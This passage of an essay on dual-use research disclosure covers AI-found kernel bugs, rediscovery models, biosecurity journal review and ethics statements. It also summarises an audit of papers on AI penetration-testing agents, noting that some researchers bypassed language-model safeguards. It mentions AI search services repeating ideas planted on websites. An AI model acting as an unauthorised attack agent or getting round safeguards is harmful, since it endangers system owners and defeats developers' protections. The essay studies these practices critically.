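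Other maintainers agreed on a public mailing list that spring. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, said independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while maintainers were still keeping them secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel maintainer, saw duplicate reports within the few days it takes to accept a fix. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

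These are maintainers' impressions and cannot be compared directly with the 2017 rates. Samba's figure of one third includes minor bugs, and Herr and colleagues cite figures from the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd in which people had already rediscovered about 28% of moderately severe flaws. The change on the kernel list is harder to dismiss, because the same people saw no duplicates before and now see them daily. Part of the increase must come from more people searching. But those people also use similar models on the same code, so they are likely to find the same bugs.

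An attacker with the same model would probably find the same kernel bugs. This does not apply to a result that only an unreleased model can reach, so the kernel's experience is weak evidence of how soon someone will match the encryption attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld.

The kernel project responded by requiring people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. The developer Greg Dahlman doubted that dropping secrecy would help, arguing in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* that AI has made flaws much easier to find but has not sped up repairs as much. Bagnall added that because models can turn a patch into an attack, it has become more important for everyone to install the patch at the same time.

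### How long a secret has to last

A simple model shows when delaying publication is worthwhile. Suppose other people rediscover a result at a constant rate of r times a year. The average wait for the first rediscovery is then 1/r years, and the chance that nobody rediscovers it within T years is e^(−rT).

A slow rediscovery rate of 0.06 a year, close to RAND's yearly figure, means an average wait of about 17 years. That is similar to the 16 years before academics published differential cryptanalysis. A fast rate of 12 a year means an average wait of one month, which is between the few days that kernel maintainers report and the nine weeks it took to match Google's quantum circuits. The table gives the chance that nobody rediscovers the result before defenders are ready.

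| Time defenders need | Slow rate (0.06 a year) | Fast rate (12 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 99.9% | 79% |
| Three months | 98.5% | 5% |
| Five years | 74% | Almost zero |

At the slow rate of rediscovery, withholding the details protects most people even if the repair takes years. At the fast rate, withholding them still works for a one-week software fix but is nearly useless for a five-year replacement of equipment, because the secret would last one month on average and defenders would be exposed for the other 59. They would be better off with an early warning about what to replace, which need not include instructions for the attack.

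The calculation so far assumes that every rediscovery ends the secrecy. Suppose instead that only one finder in a hundred is malicious and the other 99 report the result privately. At the fast rate, the chance that a malicious finder appears is only about 3% within three months, but 45% within five years. Frequent rediscovery by well-meaning researchers therefore does not prove that attackers already have the result. The risk depends as much on the proportion of malicious finders, which nobody has measured, as on the rate of rediscovery.

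Someone who means well can also end a secret by working it out and publishing it. In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fix for a serious Linux flaw was incomplete. Kim posted a new patch publicly but told only a closed group of engineers why it mattered. Someone else noticed the change, worked out its significance and announced it within days.

Actual rediscovery rates also change over time. If RAND's yearly figure applied throughout an exploit's life, the average exploit would last about 17 years instead of 6.9. Ablon and Bogart note that people rediscovered flaws first found after 2008 faster than earlier ones. Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. So a long period without rediscovery is weak evidence that a secret is safe, especially after new tools appear.

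### Why publication helps some defenders more than others

Time matters only if defenders can use it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result themselves or cannot use it. Those who gain most can apply the result but could not have discovered it. Defenders gain if the information is new to them, an effective remedy exists, and they can distribute it at reasonable cost.

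Software flaws are well suited to disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws are also easier to rediscover than scientific results. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with a 2003 paper showing how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the author, a computer security researcher, irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bomb shelter.

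Shevlane and Dafoe consider much AI research closer to research on locks than to research on software, because the weaknesses it exposes are often hard to patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. The pair therefore warned AI researchers against borrowing the disclosure customs of computer security, as both OpenAI and its critics had done over GPT-2.

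Their general test holds up better than their ranking of fields. Some software, such as the Megamos chips in cars already on the road, is as hard to replace as a lock. Patching has also become a bottleneck, as the backlog of flaws found by Mythos Preview showed. By contrast, the companies that screen DNA orders had a first fix for AI-designed toxins within weeks, although remedies in biology are supposed to be slow. An author should therefore ask how long the particular repair will take and who has to install it.

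Shevlane and Dafoe also reject one form of the inevitability argument. They think authors should consider the chance that attackers will discover a result themselves, but not the chance that another researcher will publish it. They say an author should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This would keep ten cautious groups from all publishing because each expects the others to. But the rule suits a field better than a single author whose rival will certainly publish next week, because that author's silence protects people for a week at most, unless it persuades the rival to wait too.

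### Inevitability and credit

An author with a rival close behind has both a public and a private reason to publish. Withholding the work will protect people only briefly, and the author may lose credit for the discovery. Joliot-Curie's group seems to have had both reasons in 1939.

Inevitability is a weaker reason to publish than it sounds, because it reduces the benefits of publishing as well as the harm. If someone else will release the result next month, publishing now gives the public only an extra month with it, but changes who gets credit for the discovery. The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained at a conference in 2026 that a blog post had explained the implications of one fix within three hours, "because security people love getting attention". Attackers might have worked out the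 flaw that day anyway, but users needed more than three hours to install the fix.

One way to separate the motives is to offer authors a delay that protects their priority, such as the recorded dates Breit promised or a published hash. Someone who cares only about credit should accept. Refusal is harder to interpret, because the author may doubt the promise, need a paper to win funding, or believe that defenders need the details now. The author may also be honestly mistaken about the competition, since Hill and Stein's survey found that scientists greatly overestimate how close their rivals are.

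A more practical test is whether the researchers tried to find out who else was working on the problem and how far they had got. The Paris group of 1939 believed it had many close rivals but had only one.

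## Review boards and ethics statements: how often they stop or change a paper

Scientists who need the credit and overestimate their rivals are badly placed to decide alone whether to publish, so some journals and conferences add their own checks. Biology journals may review a manuscript for security risks, while computer science conferences more often ask authors to write about the ethics of their work. The available counts suggest that neither practice often changes what is published.

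### What journal editors agreed in 2003

After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, scientists and officials asked whether journals might be helping terrorists. Editors, researchers and security experts met in Washington in January 2003, and a group of 32, including the editors of *Nature* and *Science*, then issued the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Nearly everyone at the discussions thought some information was too dangerous to publish, though they could not define it in advance.

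The group said that if an editor judged a paper's potential harm to outweigh its benefits, the authors should modify it or the journal should reject it. The group also committed journals to printing enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. These promises conflict when the dangerous part of a paper is its method. The group did not resolve the conflict, and left each journal to design its own review.

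The American Society for Microbiology has one of the more thorough systems. According to *Biorisk Management Case Study*, software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of pathogens and toxins on a US government list. Someone also checks the manuscript against a set of questions about misuse. *Science Editor*, a magazine for journal editors, reports that referees can tick a box on their review form to alert the editor. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current or former members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* ask authors to identify their own hazardous research, and may then consult security experts.

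Most journals have no written policy on dual-use manuscripts. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Twelve had such a policy, and nine had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. One editor seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, cites a 2011 survey of 127 chief editors. Nearly three quarters agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity, but only 11 had any experience with biosecurity review. Nine in ten journals without a biosecurity policy had no plans to write one. No editor reported ever refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds.

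### How seldom reviewers intervene

The most widely cited count comes from the American Society for Microbiology and appears in the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*. By 2008, the society's 11 journals had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use risks. Authors made minor changes to four and two others went unpublished, so the review changed or stopped about one manuscript in 2,700.

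According to the National Academies, the journals rejected the two unpublished manuscripts because the authors would not supply their full methods. ASM holds that a paper undermines science if nobody can repeat the work. On this account, the authors were more cautious than the journals, so the rejections are not clear examples of a journal suppressing dangerous details.

Harris gives a different account of what are probably the same two manuscripts, writing that editors and authors could not agree about removing sensitive information. One concerned smallpox, and its author published it in another journal. The other modelled anthrax attacks. *Biorisk Management Case Study*, however, states that ASM has never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns. These accounts may be compatible if ASM attributes the two refusals to incomplete methods and considers the four minor changes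 too small to count as redaction. All three accounts suggest that intervention is extremely rare, and the smallpox paper shows that a refused manuscript can still be published.

Government advice has had little more effect. Officials asked the NSABB to review only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. The manuscripts included the H5N1 papers, which the board first wanted to redact, and research on the 1918 influenza virus, which it approved. The board also suggested changes to the text of a paper on the 1918 virus, but the National Academies report that *Science* published it with an editorial and without the changes.

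The other dispute of 2005 was over a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply. PNAS had accepted the paper and sent proofs to reporters when a senior health official objected. The journal delayed publication while its representatives met with government representatives, then printed the paper as accepted, with a commentary by the president of the National Academy of Sciences.

Journal editors almost always publish hazardous research in full. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) attributes this partly to a 1985 US directive, under which the government either classifies fundamental research or lets scientists publish it freely. The directive leaves no clear place for redaction unless export controls apply, and work that a university has already done in the open is hard to classify. Editors usually ask for more detail about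 safety precautions and often add an editorial on the benefits. These changes may reassure readers, but they leave the hazardous information in the paper.

The low counts could mean that few manuscripts are dangerous, or that reviewers miss the dangerous ones. Nobody can tell which, because no one collects figures on rejections and changes across journals, according to the National Academies. Harris believes that truly risky manuscripts are rare, but also gives reasons to distrust the system. British researchers who held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists found that very few had considered how others might misuse their work. Members of a university's review panel may be lenient with a colleague because they fear being treated harshly themselves later. Even the NSABB depends on the NIH for money and staff, and the NIH funds much of the research the board judges.

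### What scientists hold back themselves

Journals cannot count papers that authors never submit. To find out about these, the National Academies and the American Association for the Advancement of Science emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 of the association's life scientists. Only 1,570 (15.7%) completed it, though others answered some of the questions. Of the 1,744 who answered a question about their own behaviour, 260 (15%) had changed their research, some in several ways, because they feared that it might help bioterrorists.

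| Change | Scientists | Share of the 1,744 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about the research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding | 58 | 3% |
| Left a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
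| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

The result surprised most of the committee that ran the survey. In an informal poll at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest, 43 of 59 people had guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such steps.

The low response rate makes 15% a poor estimate for all life scientists. A quarter of respondents had worked with pathogens or toxins on the government's list, but the committee calculated that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally be doing so at the time. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question or done the work before registration became compulsory, but people who handled dangerous organisms were probably also more likely to reply. If only the 260 had changed anything, the share would be 2.6% of the original 10,000.

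Even on that assumption, 24 scientists in the sample had withheld a manuscript, while ASM's screening of over 16,000 manuscripts had left two unpublished. The first figure counts people and the second counts papers, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that authors' own decisions keep more work out of print than journal reviews do. Scientists who considered their current research dual-use were also more likely to have changed something (38%, against 11% of the others).

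The survey does not show whether the withheld work was dangerous. Some changes may also have had more to do with suspicion of colleagues than with the content of the research. A few respondents commented that they objected to training or working with foreign scientists, which disturbed the committee.

### Botulinum redacted, horsepox published in full

In 2013, researchers at California's health department asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to let them leave the gene sequence of a new botulinum toxin out of their papers, and the journal agreed. This is the best-known redaction in a biology journal. Later tests in other laboratories showed that the toxin was less dangerous than the researchers had feared.

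Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on those tests, according to which scientists should limit dangerous information but it is unethical "to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". A team that restricts a result gains time to study it without competition, even if the team's only motive is caution. An outside body that controlled access could have removed this advantage.

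Lewis and colleagues think the likely worst case was a new terrorist weapon, not a global catastrophe, because even very lethal toxins are hard to spread widely. They therefore suggest that faster checking may have justified at least limited disclosure.

In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a Canadian team's paper on assembling horsepox virus from purchased DNA. The journal's committee on dual-use research had reviewed the manuscript and supported publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the horsepox paper, along with the 1918 and H5N1 influenza papers, among the disputed manuscripts that editors, journal committees or outside boards eventually decided to publish.

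The horsepox committee had less to gain from redaction. The main hazard in the botulinum papers was a single sequence, which the authors could leave out and release later. The horsepox sequence was already public, and much of the concern was that the team had shown it could build a relative of smallpox. Journalists had reported this six months before the paper appeared. Removing the methods might have slowed an imitator, but it could not have hidden the team's success. A journal that first sees such work as a finished manuscript can do little about the risk created by the idea itself.

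### Impact statements in machine learning

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering the work's ethical aspects and its possible effects on society, good and bad. Researchers submitting theoretical work could state that they foresaw no such effects. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. An author could therefore warn of serious misuse, change nothing else and still have the paper accepted.

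The conference separately let referees flag ethical problems. Its programme chairs reported that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to specialist ethics reviewers. The chairs rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing the risks more fully or removing a dataset. Ethics review therefore stopped or changed 11 of these 13 papers, out of more than 9,000 submitted. The concerns also included privacy and consent, so the figures do not show how many papers the chairs rejected because someone might misuse the results.

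Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the impact statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). They found that authors differed in how specific and how certain they were about the consequences, which ranged from bias and lost privacy to environmental damage. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the 2020 papers. They concluded that a requirement to write such statements needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

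By then NeurIPS had replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. The audits could not compare each paper with a version written without the requirement, so they cannot show how many authors reconsidered their work while writing. They do show why a statement alone is a weak check. The conference required authors to describe possible harms but gave them little reason to reduce those harms.

### AI agents that attack computer systems

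*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examines what authors did after recognising a danger. It covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose authors had built AI agents for penetration testing, the authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. Anyone who obtains such an agent can also use it to attack a system without the owner's permission. The agent may become more capable as language models improve, without further work by its authors.

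Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers by searching a database of published research. The other 19 were preprints that cited one of two early papers in the field, one of which Happe and Cito wrote. Happe scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it discussed misuse and whether it advised defenders, and discussed difficult cases with Cito. They based these points on conference rules and the 2012 Menlo Report, a guide to ethics in computer research. They then had two AI models score the papers again and reviewed every disagreement.

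| What the authors reported | Papers | Share of the 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting their own experiment, for example with an isolated network | 49 | 91% |
| Recognising that the work was dual-use | 31 | 57% |
| Taking at least one concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Releasing code or attack prompts | 27 | 50% |
| Withholding code or restricting access on stated security grounds | 4 | 7% |
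| Nothing about whether the code was available | 23 | 43% |

In 24 of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, researchers reported no concrete measure such as reporting a flaw, restricting access to the agent or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards in nine of the 54 papers, and none of the nine mentions telling the model's developer. The usual precautions protected the laboratory from the agent but did not protect people whom a criminal might attack with it.

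Authors who released code or prompts were more likely to mention misuse (19 of 27) than those who did not (12 of 27). With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that recognising the danger made authors less willing to release. Perhaps those who released an agent felt a greater need to explain themselves. In 39 of the 54 papers, the stated benefit was to make up for a shortage of human testers or to bring security testing to more people. Only eight cited preparing defenders for AI attackers.

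Researchers may have warned a company, consulted an ethics board or kept their code private for safety without saying so in the paper. Happe and Cito acknowledge this and treat missing information as a gap in reporting rather than grounds for accusation. On their most generous assumptions, the share of papers with some protection rises from 15% to 70%. This assumes that researchers withheld their code to prevent misuse in all 23 cases where the paper is silent, and it counts general security advice as a measure. The true figure could be almost anywhere in that range.

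The figure for concrete measures is also low partly because most of the agents carried out known attacks, so the authors had no new flaw to report. Only one paper described new vulnerabilities in ordinary software, and its authors disclosed them. But reporting a flaw would not have settled whether to release the agent, because strangers could use it against any system that still had known weaknesses.

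### Why the 2026 conference rules may not help much

By 2026 six major computer security conferences had ethics rules and reserved the right to reject papers that did not comply. USENIX Security's are the most demanding. Its authors must identify the people whom the work might affect, weigh harms against benefits and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe their precautions or list the harms they have left unaddressed. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires a separate ethics section but specifies less of what it must contain. NDSS tells authors to anticipate and address the harm that publication might cause. Two of the six, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, give only a sentence or two of guidance.

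Most of the 54 papers predate these rules, and few would have met the strictest ones. Authors included a separate ethics section in 20 papers, but they explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision to proceed in only four.

Happe and Cito expect the rules to produce fuller ethics sections but little extra protection. Authors can satisfy most of the rules by documenting harms. The requirement to report vulnerabilities does not apply to an agent that uses known attacks, and an experiment on an isolated network with no human participants seldom needs an ethics board. USENIX lets authors list harms they have not reduced. An author could therefore describe the danger in detail, release the agent and still comply.

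Referees could make a difference by rejecting papers whose authors took no precautions, but the audit covers too few papers written under the new rules to test this prediction. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask what authors have done to prevent misuse and what remaining harm they accept. Their checklist would also require authors to consider how better AI models might change the risk, to tell AI developers about bypassed safeguards and to advise defenders.

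*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), accepted for NDSS 2027, gives a more concrete reason for publishing. The researchers found that AI search services would repeat an invented idea after someone posted it on ordinary websites. They published to warn those who could act on this, writing that their work would "help AI-search platforms audit citation sources" and adding, "we disclose the observed vulnerabilities to affected stakeholders". But the search services may not be able to remove the weakness completely, because they can choose which websites to trust but can't control who posts on them.

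### Proposals for deciding what to withhold

In 2017, fourteen years after the journal editors' statement, the National Academies found that scientists still had no agreed guidelines on when to change or refuse a dangerous paper. Several authors have proposed procedures, which differ mainly in who would decide and at what stage.

Harris suggests that funding agencies could require applicants to assess the risks and plan how they will communicate the results before the research begins. Journals could then adopt a common policy of refusing papers whose authors had skipped the assessment or broken the plan. A shared policy would make it harder for authors to take a rejected paper to a more lenient journal. If a journal redacted a paper, officials could use export licences to decide who received the missing details. Harris sees this as an orderly legal process, though Fouchier's experience with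 Dutch export rules suggests that many scientists would resist it.

*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies help set criteria in advance for redacting or delaying details. Researchers with a legitimate need could use the most hazardous data through a secure system that records who views what. Criteria written beforehand would be harder to relax for a famous author or an exciting result.

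Journal policies cannot stop authors from first posting their work on a preprint server, where it appears without peer review. AI might help screen the large number of preprints. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026) describes a system that used word filters and a language model to search about 52,000 biology preprints for dual-use content. Someone would still have to judge the flagged papers, preferably before they went online.

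*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, a procedure for ruling on information hazards, and independent checks of safety claims. In its pilot study of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person scored it, but the pattern resembles Happe and Cito's finding that authors often acknowledged a problem in writing without reporting that anyone had acted on it.

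Some proposals would give the decision to a new body. Former NSABB members have called for a national board to help editors who lack security expertise, and for an international group of experts without conflicts of interest. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* during the H5N1 dispute, wanted an international system that could also give vetted scientists the details a journal left out. Harris thinks national and international bodies could do more than the other options but would be the hardest to create. An international body could stop authors from publishing abroad to avoid strict rules, and other countries might trust it more than an American one. But governments would first have to agree on which research it covered and who could see the results.
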